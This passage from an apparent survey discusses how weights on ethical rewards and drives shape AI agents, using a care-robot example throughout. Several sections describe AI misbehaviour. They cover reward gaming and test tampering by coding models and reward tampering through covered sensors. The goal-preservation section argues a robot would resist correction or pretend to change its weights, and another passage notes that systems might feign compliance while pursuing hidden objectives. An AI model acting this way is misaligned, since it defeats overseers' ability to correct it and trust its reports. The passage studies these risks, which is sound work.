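The threshold depends on the penalty that ethical conduct carries in the environment. Suppose Ann and Ben move to opposite ends of the care home, so that the robot's penalty for helping both rises from 6 to 12. Helping both now scores higher than helping only Ann when −12 + 10w is greater than −1 + 7w, so w must be above 3.67. If the designer retrained the robot in the new layout but kept the old weight of 1.7, it would learn to help only Ann.

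In Dargasz's main example, the agent carries a package across a narrow bridge. It may collide with people on the bridge and push them into the water, and it can rescue people who have fallen in. The algorithm gave a weight of 0.53 when every episode began from the same position, and 3.56 when Dargasz required ethical conduct from every possible state. In the most demanding state, the agent had almost reached its destination and had to turn back to save someone. For the layout where nobody is in danger of drowning, she used a weight of 2.39.

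The weight also depends on the units of the ethical reward. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) used the civility game again in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, with the bin worth 0.24 and a threshold weight of 7. Yet they report training the agent with a weight of 0.71, which on the new scale would make throwing the garbage at the other agent the best policy. The agent learned to use the bin and its ethical total settled at 2.4, so they probably ran the test on the old scale. The slip is minor, but a designer who copied a weight from one reward function to another could make the same mistake with worse results.

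Recalculation gets harder as environments grow. According to *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, 2025), an earlier team that wanted to embed the value of helping others in a resource-gathering survival game had to shrink it to a 3 × 4 grid with two agents. Mayoral-Macau is developing an approximate version. It trains a policy that puts ethics strictly first, then searches for roughly the smallest w that makes other agents behave as ethically as that policy. He reports promising results with five agents on a full-sized map, but gives no figures.

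Other papers extend the method. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) replaces the two-part ethical reward with one for complying with a set of norms. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) adapts the guarantee to groups of agents. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) handles several values at once. The researchers trained a simulated autonomous vehicle to respect safety, comfort and achievement (the vehicle's own objective), and its behaviour changed with the order in which they ranked the three.

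### Experiments with social rewards

Other researchers chose moral weights by hand and studied what groups of agents learned. The early experiments are now mainly of historical interest. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) built Fehr and Schmidt's formula into the rewards of simulated agents. In one game, apples grow only if somebody spends time cleaning a river. In another, apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many. An agent that has just eaten an apple is ahead of the others only for a moment, so the researchers used the formula to compare running averages of recent rewards.

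The two halves of the formula helped in different games. Agents that disliked being ahead were more willing to clean the river, and agents that disliked being behind punished those who picked too many apples. The form of inequity aversion that makes agents cooperate therefore depends on the problem they face.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning*, gave each agent a target angle based on social value orientation. The agent received

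own reward − w × |target angle − actual angle|

where the tangent of the actual angle is the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. Agents that trained in groups with varied targets tended to learn policies that performed better and worked more widely than agents from uniform groups.

This formula resembles λ but does not implement utilitarianism. If the agent and the others each earn 4, the actual angle is 45°, and an agent with a 45° target incurs no penalty. If the others' average rises to 12, the angle becomes 71.6° and the agent's total reward falls, even though the others are better off and its own earnings haven't changed. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent others from gaining when it gains nothing itself.

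In 2023, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi gave pairs of simple learning agents different moral rewards and had them play social dilemmas, and in 2024 they extended this to larger populations. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), by the same authors, applied the idea to a small language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, which they trained on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. The model played against a program that copied its last move, and against another model in training.

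The utilitarian reward was the sum of the two players' payoffs. Cooperating raises that sum by 2 whatever the other player does, from 4 to 6 against a cooperator and from 2 to 4 against a defector. An agent that added λ times the other player's payoff to its own would cooperate in both cases at any λ above 1/3, so this game cannot distinguish a utilitarian (λ = 1) from an agent that gives the other player's payoff half as much weight (λ = 1/2). The deontological reward was a penalty for defecting against a player who had just cooperated. The penalty did not apply if the other player had just defected.

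The training worked, and it also made a model unlearn a selfish strategy. Some strategies carried over to other games. Tennant and colleagues report that deontological training carried over better than utilitarian training across four other games with simple payoff tables.

That result may reflect the norms more than the model's moral learning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a model can satisfy the utilitarian reward by learning always to cooperate, but this habit fails in a game where both players do best by defecting. The deontological norm does not depend on payoffs, so the same habit satisfies it in every game. The deontological model may therefore have generalized better because it had less to learn.

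A later project, *MoralReason* (2025), uses written moral scenarios instead of games. It trains a language model to decide according to a chosen moral framework, then tests it on scenarios it has not seen. The test prompt describes the model only as a helpful assistant, so any sign of the framework has to come from the training.

### When the weights act

When a care robot calculates its scores as it runs, a new weight takes effect immediately. If the designer lowers λ from 1 to 0.5, the score for helping Ann falls from 6 to 2.5, and the robot recharges at its next decision. A robot trained with λ = 1 has learned to help Ann, and will keep helping her after the designer edits the reward, until someone retrains it.

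Changing the weights of a drive-based agent does not always change its behavior immediately. Mikeda and Goertzel's chatbots would use their weights at every turn of a conversation. But in Yoshida and Man's food-sharing simulation, the coupling between the two agents affected only the reward. Once a Possessor had learned to pass food, setting the coupling to zero would not have stopped it unless it kept learning. Control therefore depends on whether the agent uses the weights when it chooses an action.

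Weights that act only in training have the advantage that they do not change with the agent's condition. A trained robot can still treat Ann differently when its battery is low, but only if doing so earned more reward under the weights the designer chose.

### Reading and changing the weights

An inspector can read w in the code for a reward as easily as λ in the code for a decision. But w describes what the training rewarded, which may differ from what the agent learned. Q-learning finds the best policy in the civility game if it has enough practice, but a large neural network in a complicated environment may never find the best one. A guarantee about optimal policies then does not apply to the trained agent. Dargasz's delivery agent has a milder version of this problem. The thesis gives its weight in training as 3.45, slightly below the calculated 3.56, so the guarantee may not have held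 in every state.

Dargasz also points out that such an agent has no moral reasoning to examine, so one can assess it only by the rewards it collects. An inspector of a running agent that uses λ at least knows which calculation produced the choice, but still has to check the agent's estimates of how much its help is worth to Ann and Ben.

Explicit moral rewards are easier to understand than the usual training of language models, in which developers collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better and train the model to produce the preferred kind. Tennant and colleagues object that the values in such data are opaque and implicit. People can inspect and debate a penalty for defecting against a cooperator more directly than the values implied by a hundred thousand preferences.

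Designers can make the trade-offs more visible by keeping the rewards separate. For this reason, *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a list of rewards instead of a single number. Vamplew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the same approach for reconciling multiple values. In the civility game, the separate values show that using the bin instead of moving the garbage aside lowers task value by 1.68 and raises ethical value by 2.4. At w = 0.71, the combined totals for the two actions are 2.29 and 2.27, which hide the choice between speed and civility.

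### New situations

A running agent can apply a weight to any situation whose effects it can estimate. Suppose helping a new resident, Clara, would benefit her by 9 and set the care robot back by 3. With λ = 1, helping her scores 6, and the robot needs no further training to rank this above recharging. A trained policy may handle Clara well if she resembles the people in its training, but the reward doesn't guarantee this.

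Dargasz's experiments come closest to a direct test. She compared the agent trained on a weighted reward with one that makes moral decisions as it runs. The second agent has no drives. It learns rules from a simulated judge, such as that a person in the water is a reason to rescue them, and learns which rule takes priority when two conflict. Separate networks then carry out the rescue, avoid collisions on the bridge or deliver the package.

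In the environment where it had trained, the weighted agent did better than the agent with rules. Over 1,000 episodes, it delivered every package, pushed nobody off the bridge and made 874 rescues. The agent with rules occasionally pushed people off and made fewer rescues. The weighted agent had learned that it could wait for someone on the bridge to move out of the way and still reach a drowning person in time. It had also learned where a person was going to fall in, and waited there.

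These skills depended on the details of that environment. Dargasz then made drowning and pushing matters of chance and put the agent with rules in a situation where it had to cross an occupied bridge to reach someone in the water. The agent had learned to put rescue first, and it still did so every time. With a 10% risk of drowning at each step, it rescued 761 people in 1,000 episodes and pushed 456 off the bridge. With a 30% risk, it rescued 413 and pushed 450. At the higher risk, it pushed more people into the water than it saved, which suggests that it should have changed its priorities.

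Dargasz also moved the place where people fell in. Rescues had succeeded in 536 of 537 cases, but after the move they succeeded in only 99 of 396, because the agent kept heading for the old place. The moral rule was still correct, so only the rescue network needed retraining, after which the agent made 417 rescues in 1,000 episodes. The weighted agent would have needed a new w and complete retraining. A drive-based robot that learned its skills in one building could fail in the same way in another, because it could have a strong urge to help Ben and still look for him in the wrong place.

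Language models meet far more varied situations than a delivery agent on a grid, but their moral behaviour is often unstable. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) draws on earlier studies in which models gave different verdicts on the same dilemma when asked again or when the wording changed superficially. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) had models play the Prisoner's Dilemma in a setting about green production. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o stayed relatively cooperative, while DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 cooperated little whatever their opponent did. These models are now old, and none was trained on an explicit moral reward for the game. The differences still suggest that knowing developers trained a model to behave well is not enough to infer how it will treat others in a new setting.

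### Gaming the score

Agents sometimes earn reward in a way that their designers did not intend, which researchers call reward gaming or reward hacking. When Dargasz placed the weighted agent next to its destination, the agent walked around the destination, because delivering the package would have ended the episode and any chance of earning a reward for a later rescue. This maximised the agent's reward but kept it from delivering the package.

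Ethical embedding cannot prevent an agent from exploiting a badly chosen ethical reward, because it guarantees only that the agent will put that reward first. Suppose a designer measures a care robot's kindness by how often residents press a button marked "thank you". If the weight w on this reward is large enough, the robot's best policy is whatever produces the most presses, even if that means pestering residents, pressing the button itself or neglecting its other tasks.

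More capable agents still game their rewards. Language models that write software have tampered with the tests used to check their work, or written code that passes the tests without solving the task. Models have also done this in evaluations after training, so the gaming does not necessarily stop when training ends.

A drive-based agent can game its own measurements, for instance by leaving the room where Ann is crying, and people can manipulate it by faking distress. If the agent uses its drives while it runs, both remain possible for as long as it operates. An agent that no longer learns and only follows fixed habits will not develop new tricks after training, though it will keep those it has already learned.

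A set point limits how far a robot will go to satisfy a need, but it doesn't stop the robot from cheating. A robot that needs 5 presses of the "thank you" button a day may still press it 5 times itself, and if the need returns every morning, the robot has a motive to do this every day.

### How much testing each approach has had

Reward-based designs have had much more testing, but most of it does not answer the questions a designer would ask. Vishwanath and colleagues found that research teams seldom used the same test settings, and only tasks about sharing resources fairly were widely used. The teams usually compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethics, instead of with an agent built on another theory or method. An agent rewarded for using the bin can be expected to use it more often than one without that reward. Vishwanath and colleagues also found that most papers did not state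 which ethical view they implemented, and they warn against "anecdotal ethics" that reflects the developers' own moral judgements.

The evidence for drive-based designs is thinner. It comes mostly from small simulations with mixed results, and Mikeda and Goertzel's architecture has no reported tests. No experiment with either kind of agent put a robot among people who needed care, and none gave the same task to a drive-based agent and one with a morally weighted reward, so the results cannot show which approach works better in a care home.

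### The case for each approach

Defenders of moral rewards can argue that a learning agent may find good behaviour its designer did not think of. A designer who wants a robot to save people from drowning may not think of telling it to wait where they tend to fall in, but an agent that maximises the right reward can discover this by itself. Training also lets the agent account for effects far in the future, which an agent that evaluates only its next action can miss. Where the conditions of ethical embedding hold, the designer also gets a proof about every optimal policy, which no drive-based design can match.

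Mayoral-Macau adds an argument about responsibility. If each owner chooses how much weight an agent gives to ethics, some owners will choose badly. If a designer instead builds the weight into a shared training environment, owners can use any learning algorithm, because acting ethically earns the most reward there. This could suit delivery robots from different companies that all train in the same simulator, for example. It works only if the owners use that simulator with its rewards unchanged and the simulator is realistic enough.

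The best argument for drives that act at run time is that people can quickly correct the weights, which they will get wrong at first. If the staff of a care home found that the robot gave Ann too much attention and Ben too little, they could correct the weight that afternoon. With a trained policy, they would have to report the problem, wait for a new version and hope that the retraining had not changed anything else. A drive-based robot can also report which deficit made it act, which gives the staff something specific to check, such as an estimate of Ben's loneliness that has been stuck at zero since he changed rooms.

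The force of these arguments depends on the setting. Moral rewards seem the better choice in a narrow, stable environment that a designer can simulate well, because the agent can learn skills that nobody would have thought to specify and the weight rarely needs recalculating. Where the people, the building and the priorities keep changing, quick adjustment of the weights matters more than a guarantee that applies to an earlier environment. A care home is mostly a changing environment, but its robot still has to learn how to lift people and find its way around.

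### Designs that combine them

A robot can learn its skills from rewards and still apply moral weights when it chooses an action. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* describes an agent that learns two estimates for each action, one of future task reward and one of future compliance with norms. The agent chooses an action by adding the two estimates, with a weight on compliance. A care robot could similarly keep separate estimates of its own welfare, Ann's and Ben's, and multiply those for the residents by λ.

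Changing λ after training may not change the robot's behaviour, because each estimate assumes something about what the robot will do next. Suppose the robot trained with λ = 0. Whenever it started down the corridor towards Ben's room, it soon turned back to the charger, so it learned to estimate Ben's benefit from the first step as zero. Multiplying that estimate by a larger λ still gives zero, so the robot would have to learn again what happens when it completes the journey.

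One solution is to learn several policies in advance. In the civility game, only three policies are best for any value of w, so an agent that stored all three could switch between them as soon as someone changed the weight. Larger environments may have too many policies to store. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) developed a method called MORAL that avoids computing several policies. It learns rewards from demonstrations by different people, keeps a probability distribution over how much weight each reward should have, and tunes a single agent to a user's preferences. They tested it in simulations of a delivery task and an emergency in which norms conflicted.

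Designers can also combine explicit rewards with learned ones, as *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) proposes. For the care robot, the designer might write a fixed penalty for lying to residents and let the robot learn from the staff's feedback what counts as a considerate visit. People could inspect the explicit part, and the learned part could cover details that nobody can write down. The designer would still have to weight the two parts against each other, since enough praise for considerate visits could otherwise outweigh the penalty for a lie.

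A modular design, like Dargasz's agent with rules, would probably suit a care home best. Separate networks would learn to lift, fetch and navigate, each from its own reward, and drives with readable weights would determine which one the robot used. The networks and the weights could be changed separately, so the designer could retrain navigation if Ben moved to another room, and the staff could raise his weight if they thought the robot was neglecting him. But the modules would not learn to serve several goals at once, which Dargasz's weighted agent did by waiting for the bridge to clear. The robot might therefore pass Ann's door with an empty tray on its way to fetch her a glass of water.

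## Choosing the weights and keeping them in place

Someone has to choose a care robot's weights. The weights then have to stay in place while the robot learns and while the people around it try to get more of its attention.

### Who decides

By default, the designer chooses the weights. Rolf and Crook object in *What if* that an ethical system fixed in advance may reflect the designers' preferences more than those of the people who live with the robot. The problem is worst when a robot faces tasks that nobody planned for. They imagine a household robot whose owner sends it to a cash machine. Inside the home it could take any object its owner wanted, so it may have no concept of possession. If it cannot withdraw the money, its ethical system may not rule out stealing.

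The designer could instead ask carers what the robot should do. In the robot's original choice, a carer who says it should help only Ann implies a social weight λ between 5/7 and 5/3, and one who says it should help both residents implies a λ above 5/3. With enough such questions, the designer could estimate each carer's λ and use the median. But people's answers depend on how the choice would affect them. In surveys that Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published in 2016, most people approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, but preferred to ride in cars that protected passengers. Ann might similarly want the home's robot to be impartial but her own to favour her.

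The agent could also learn its weights from experience. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) tested this with simulated agents based on virtue ethics, which starts from an agent's character rather than rules or consequences. A hundred agents live on a central island and cross bridges to four others, only one of which has food at any time. Agents can starve, and on the way out each has a 10% chance of falling into the water, where it drowns unless another agent that crossed the same bridge that day rescues it.

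Each agent has three dispositions (honesty, generosity and courage), each a number from −1 to 1. An agent with honesty above 0 tells others where the food is, if it knows, and one with honesty below 0 lies. An agent with generosity above 0 gives food to beggars. An agent attempts a rescue if its courage is higher than the strength of the current, which varies at random between −1 and 1. After each response, the agent checks whether the act served its standard of success and adjusts the disposition by 0.1. New agents, usually with the average dispositions of two others, replace those that die.

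Stenseke compared three standards of success: the agent's own interest, praise from other agents, and a hybrid of selfish and selfless aims. In some runs, agents could also copy the dispositions of a "moral exemplar", a more successful agent with the same standard. The table shows death rates after 1,000 days, averaged over ten runs. The rate is the number of deaths per day divided by 5, so a rate of 3 means about 15 deaths a day.

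| Standard of success | Without exemplars | With exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| None (no learning) | 2.45 | not run |
| Own interest | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| Selfish and selfless hybrid | 1.84 | 1.80 |

The selfish agents did worst because they neither rescued others nor shared food, and copying the most successful of them made matters worse. Learning from praise was only slightly better than no learning, which surprised Stenseke. He attributes this partly to reckless self-sacrifice, and the rescue rule shows why. If the current is s, a rescue attempt succeeds with probability (1 − s)/2. Both agents live if it succeeds and both die if it fails, so an attempt leaves 1 − s agents alive on average. If nobody else would try, doing nothing leaves one alive. A rescue attempt therefore saves lives on average only when s is below 0, so the best level of courage is about 0. But praise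 rewards rescues whatever the current, which pushes courage towards 1.

The agents learned their dispositions, but Stenseke chose the standards that guided the learning, and that choice greatly affected how many agents died. A care robot might learn a good value of λ in the same way, but somebody would first have to decide what counts as good. The care robot also cannot avoid conflicts between dispositions, which the simulation leaves out: each situation involves only one disposition, so honesty never conflicts with generosity.

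### Dividing weight among theories

A designer who cannot decide between moral theories can combine several. Philosophers such as William MacAskill have proposed treating moral uncertainty much like uncertainty about facts. The designer gives each theory a credence, a number for how likely the theory is to be right. For each option, the robot multiplies the score under each theory by that theory's credence and adds up the results. It then takes the option with the highest total.

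Suppose the designer's credence is 0.2 in egoism, 0.4 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in altruism.

| Option | Egoism | Utilitarianism | Altruism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Help Ann | −1 | 6 | 7 | **5.0** |
| Help both | −6 | 4 | 10 | 4.4 |

The robot helps Ann. With these three norms, the method just produces another social weight. The robot's own welfare counts under egoism and utilitarianism, whose credences sum to 0.6, and other people's welfare counts under utilitarianism and altruism, whose credences sum to 0.8. The robot therefore acts as if λ were 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33.

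The difficulty is that all the theories must be scored on the same scale. Doubling altruism's scores, to 0, 14 and 20, does not change what altruism recommends, but the totals become 2.4, 7.8 and 8.4, and the robot helps both residents. The designer can reply that all three norms use the same welfare figures and so share a natural scale. But a theory that forbids lying has no welfare figures, and nothing in it determines how bad a lie is in units of Ann's comfort. If the designer picks a very large number, a credence of 1% in that theory could be enough to determine everything the robot does.

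One response is to give each theory's best option a score of 1 and its worst a score of 0. Helping only Ann then scores highest, at 0.78, against 0.40 for helping both and 0.20 for recharging. However, each score now depends on the robot's other options. Suppose it could also do something that would harm the residents by 90 in total. Altruism's 0-to-1 scale would then cover a range of 100 instead of 10, and the gap between helping both and helping only Ann would shrink from 0.3 to 0.03, even though no sensible robot would take the harmful option.

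Another response is to let the theories vote, as Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman did with simulated learning agents in 2021. If each theory gets votes in proportion to its credence, helping Ann beats recharging by 0.8 to 0.2 and beats helping both by 0.6 to 0.4, whatever scales the theories use. But a simple majority vote ignores how much is at stake under each theory, so a theory under which the choice barely matters can outvote one under which it is extremely important.

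### What can move the weights

Even if λ stays fixed, learning can change the quantity it multiplies. Suppose Ann's call light goes out whenever the robot has helped her, and the robot learns to value events that accompany reward. Each time, it moves its estimate of an event's value halfway towards the reward it has just received. If helping Ann earns 8, the estimated value of the light going out rises from 0 to 4, then 6, then 7. The robot might now unscrew the bulb to make the light go out. If it still measures Ann's need in some other way, it earns nothing, and the estimate falls to 3.5. If the light is its only evidence of her need, it never discovers the mistake.

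A robot might also tamper with a sensor. If Ann wears a comfort monitor and the robot's goal is a high reading, taping over the monitor may raise the reading more than a visit would. This is reward tampering, which interferes with the measurement itself, whereas reward gaming exploits a badly chosen reward. Researchers studying such tampering have proposed that an agent should judge each plan by applying its current measure of success to the outcome it predicts. The robot would then compare plans by Ann's predicted comfort rather than the monitor's predicted reading, so it would gain nothing from the tape. But this works only if the robot can distinguish her comfort from the reading, which is hard if it learned about comfort entirely from the monitor.

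Other people can also move the weights, and not only by faking distress. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, points out that an attacker who corrupts an agent's observations or memory can influence its behaviour long afterwards. For example, one of Ben's relatives might add a false note to the robot's memory that Clara dislikes visits. Revoking the relative's access would not help Clara until somebody found and deleted the note.

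Ordinary social pressure may be a greater risk. Rolf and Crook propose robots that learn ethics from the people around them, through drives for empathy, obedience and social acceptance. They concede that such robots could also learn people's faults. They cite Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which participants gave what they believed were electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. If overworked care home staff disapproved of long visits to Ben, a robot driven to seek their acceptance would learn to neglect him.

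Steven Byrnes calls a similar drive in people Approval Reward. In the discussion of his essay *Social drives 2*, a reader argues that this drive can keep people enforcing a norm, but that they must have started for some other reason. If so, a robot that seeks approval will tend to preserve the norms it finds, whether good or bad.

### Agents that protect their own goals

An agent that can edit its own code could change its weights directly. In his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, Stephen Omohundro argued that a goal-directed agent will usually avoid doing this, because it judges any proposed change by its current goals, and by that standard a future self with different goals would usually act badly. In his example, an agent that loves books has a strong reason to prevent anyone from changing its goals so that it enjoys burning them, because its future self would then destroy what it now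 values.

The same reasoning applies to the care robot. If a robot with λ = 1 considers setting λ to 0, it predicts that it would then recharge, which scores 4 by its present standard, instead of helping Ann, which scores 6. So it leaves λ alone. But if a robot with λ = 0 considers setting λ to 1, it predicts that it would then help Ann, which scores −1 by its present standard, instead of recharging, which scores 4. So it also leaves λ alone, and has the same reason to stop the staff from changing it. The argument therefore supports a drive-based design only if the weights were right to begin with, since it also implies that a robot with the wrong weights will resist correction.

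Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as when other agents can see an agent's goals and respond to them. If the staff would scrap any robot with λ = 0, an egoist robot might raise its own λ to survive. It would do even better by only pretending to raise it, if the staff didn't find out.

The argument also assumes that the agent judges every change by one stable standard, but the care robot's standard varies with its battery level. At a level of 5, it ranks recharging above helping Ann. If it judged an edit to its code by its urges at that moment, it might reduce the weight it gives the residents, and the lower weight would remain after it had recharged. Allowing edits only when the battery is at its set point would not solve the problem, because the robot would then give its own welfare no weight and might delete the drive that makes it recharge.

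*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) proposes giving a self-modifying system goals about its own goals. The system could aim to keep its goals stable or to let them change at a moderate rate. A system that had long failed to satisfy its goals would prefer moderate change to being stuck with goals it could not achieve. The proposal makes stability more likely but does not guarantee it. If the system cannot establish that the conditions for either kind of control hold, its goals may change more freely.

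### A stability condition

The mathematics behind that proposal also appears in MetaMo, the framework from which Mikeda and Goertzel take their last stage. MetaMo requires that

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y) + ε, with c < 1

Here x and y are possible motivational states, each made up of the agent's goals and modulators. F is the update from one state to the next, in which the agent appraises the situation and makes a decision. The distance between two states is measured by d, and ε is a small allowance for error. The condition means that each update multiplies the distance between any two states by at most c, apart from this allowance.

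Suppose c is 0.5, ε is 1, and the states of two copies of a robot start 40 apart because one has just had an upsetting conversation. If both then get the same inputs, their states are at most 21 apart after one update, 11.5 after two and 6.75 after three. This bound approaches ε/(1 − c), which is 2, so a small disturbance can't grow into a large difference over many updates. If ε is 0, the distance approaches 0, and repeating the same update takes the agent toward a single final state wherever it started.

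The condition does not determine whether that final state is a good one. Take the simplest case, in which the state consists only of λ, and compare two updates:

F(λ) = 0.5λ + 0.5

F(λ) = 0.5λ

Both updates halve the distance between any two values of λ, so both satisfy the condition with c = 0.5 and ε = 0. Under the first, λ approaches 1 and the robot becomes a utilitarian, while under the second, λ approaches 0 and it becomes an egoist. If the designer sets λ to 1, the second update reduces it to 0.5 after one step and 0.25 after two. The condition prevents two copies of the robot from drifting apart, but allows both to drift away from the value the designer chose.

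It also does not prevent nearby states from leading to different acts. With the original figures, a robot recharges at λ = 0.71 but helps Ann at λ = 0.72.

MetaMo also limits how far the agent moves in one cycle by making the step size depend on two general goals. Individuation, which favours continuity and safety, makes the step smaller, and transcendence, which favours growth, makes it larger. Small steps give people more time to notice a change, but they do not stop it. An agent that covers 6% of the remaining distance to a fixed target in each cycle will have covered about 95% of the original distance after 50 cycles.

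Mikeda and Goertzel acknowledge that they have not finished connecting their scoring formula to MetaMo's guarantee. They also worry that a system could learn to simulate compliance while pursuing a hidden objective, so they propose keeping records of the system's states and actions that people can audit.

### Building in care

Some researchers want to give AI systems a caring drive from the start. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed building something like maternal instincts into them. He thought people would not be able to keep a much more intelligent system submissive, and the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He also thought most such systems would not want to remove the instinct, because they would not want people to die. This is Omohundro's argument,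 and it again offers safety only if the system cares about the right things, since a system that cared about the wrong things would also keep its instinct.

Hinton admitted that he did not know how to build the instinct. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, thought this approach framed the problem wrongly, and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. A mother often overrules a small child for the child's own good. Ann is an adult, and a care-home robot that treated her like a baby might not let her go for a walk. Parents also favour their own children, so a robot with a parental attachment to Ann might neglect Ben.

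Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, replied that Hinton's idea was a simplified version of one he himself had advocated for years. He wants AI systems that can act only to achieve objectives people give them, subject to hard-wired guardrails. The two main guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy, alongside many simpler ones, such as not running people over. He compared these guardrails to the instincts and drives of animals.

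LeCun described a design of this kind in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. A fixed part of the system, the intrinsic cost module, measures how bad a state is:

intrinsic cost = u₁ × cost₁ + u₂ × cost₂ + …

Each cost term works like a drive, and LeCun held that learning must not be able to alter the module containing these terms, to keep the agent from drifting into bad behaviour. But a separate module, the configurator, sets the weights u so that the agent can focus on different things at different times. If the configurator can set the weight on empathy to 0, the empathy term can remain as the designer wrote it but have no effect on what the agent does. To prevent this, the designer would have to set a lower limit on that weight that the configurator could not change.

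Byrnes objected in 2023 that LeCun's plan leaves the main problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to write hard-wired costs that would give a learning agent the motives its designers want. In *Social drives 1*, he argues that the human brain has something like a reward function with dozens of innate terms, such as that pain is bad and that eating when hungry is good. Some of these terms are social, and he thinks understanding how they work might help people align AI.

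Byrnes's preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) describes an obstacle that a designer would also face. Byrnes holds that the cortex learns its concepts from scratch, while genes specify the circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that produce innate reactions. Genes therefore cannot connect those circuits in advance to the pattern of cortical activity that will come to mean that a friend is in pain. Similarly, a designer can write λ into a formula, but cannot attach it to a neural network's concept of Ann's pain without finding out how the network represents that concept.

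Such a drive also might not last. If noticing Ann's pain is unpleasant, a learning system might learn not to notice it. A reader's comment on *Neuroscience of human social instincts* gives a reason to doubt this. The knowledge that lets someone recognise another person's pain is usually useful for other things, so the system would lose more reward by unlearning it than it would gain. This seems right about general knowledge but less so about habits of attention, since a robot could keep all its medical knowledge and still learn to look away from Ann.

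Byrnes's own list of what human social instincts produce includes spite as well as compassion, so a designer who copied those instincts would also have to select among them.

### Artificial Id

Shkolnikov proposes a different arrangement, in which a small adaptive component, the artificial id, decides whether an agent continues, stops or changes what it is doing. A general reasoning model, the ego, works out how to carry out that decision. The names are only an analogy with Freud's. In the experiments, the drive is shaped by whether behaviour helps to keep the system going, so it is not a caring drive.

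Shkolnikov tested a simple version of the id in a simulated Petri dish. A controller with twenty parameters steers a body, and the controller's lifetime runs out twenty times more slowly near food. When that lifetime ends, a mutated copy of a surviving controller takes over the same body. No controller receives a reward or an instruction to find food. Each condition had 2,048 parallel lineages and three independent runs.

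In the first world, a crude guidance signal already brought the body close to the food. The surviving controllers applied a constant backward push that kept the body just inside the feeding area, and did not learn to steer, although a hand-built controller that used the sensors did better. In the second world, the guidance was out of date, and the controllers learned to use their sensors. They spent 68%, 74% and 86% of their time near food in the three runs, compared with 40.5% for the best constant push.

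In the third world, Shkolnikov reversed the left and right signals from the food sensor halfway through. Controllers that could no longer adapt steered away from the food and spent less than 1% of their time near it. Populations that kept mutating recovered and again beat the best constant push in all three runs.

This result supports arguments both for and against fixed weights. A care robot that could not adapt would keep misreading Ann after her way of expressing pain had changed. But the process that replaced an outdated habit could also replace a good one that made the system less likely to persist. Shkolnikov therefore wants hard constraints and permissions to stay outside the adaptive part, so that the id cannot expand what it is allowed to do.

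The experiments did not test those safeguards or whether the id's drive would persist from one task to another, and none of them connected the id to a reasoning model. They demonstrated two of the nine risks that Shkolnikov lists: unintended strategies and changes in behaviour during operation. He describes a third, the erosion of alignment, as implied by the results, and the other six, including manipulation by attackers and incomplete shutdown, as untested.

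### Language models

An ordinary language model has no base weights or λ for an inspector to read. Researchers can still estimate how generously it behaves, and some have changed how generous it is by altering its internal activity.

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in the Dictator Game, where a player divides a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. With a neutral prompt, the model gave away 46.4% on average. It gave 49.1% when the prompt described it as a generous decision maker and 22.1% when the prompt described it as selfish. People give about 28%.

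If each person's welfare is the square root of the money they receive, someone with social weight λ gives away a share of λ²/(1 + λ²). On these figures, the neutral model then acts as if λ were 0.93 and the selfish one as if it were 0.53, so one word in a prompt has a large effect. But no single λ seems to describe the model. In the Trust Game, the money an investor sends normally grows before it reaches the other player, which should make a generous investor send more. With no prompt about its character, the model sent only 16.4%.

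To find what inside the model caused the difference, Zhang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many separate features, with only a few active at once. They picked 2,048 features that differed consistently between the generous and selfish prompts. They then kept the generous prompt but gave some of these features the values they had under the selfish one. Giving fell by 10.3 percentage points when they changed one group of features, compared with 0.6 for a random set of the same size. The features in that group were more active on reasoning problems than on tasks such as judging sentiment, and the drop shows that they help to cause the giving.

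Zhang and colleagues also combined features into a steering vector, a pattern that they could add to the model's activity or subtract from it under any prompt. Adding it raised the average investment in the Trust Game from 16.4% to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 2.8%. The vector came from the Dictator Game, so its effect carried over to a different game. It barely changed the model's answers to three short reasoning problems, but that is a small test for side effects.

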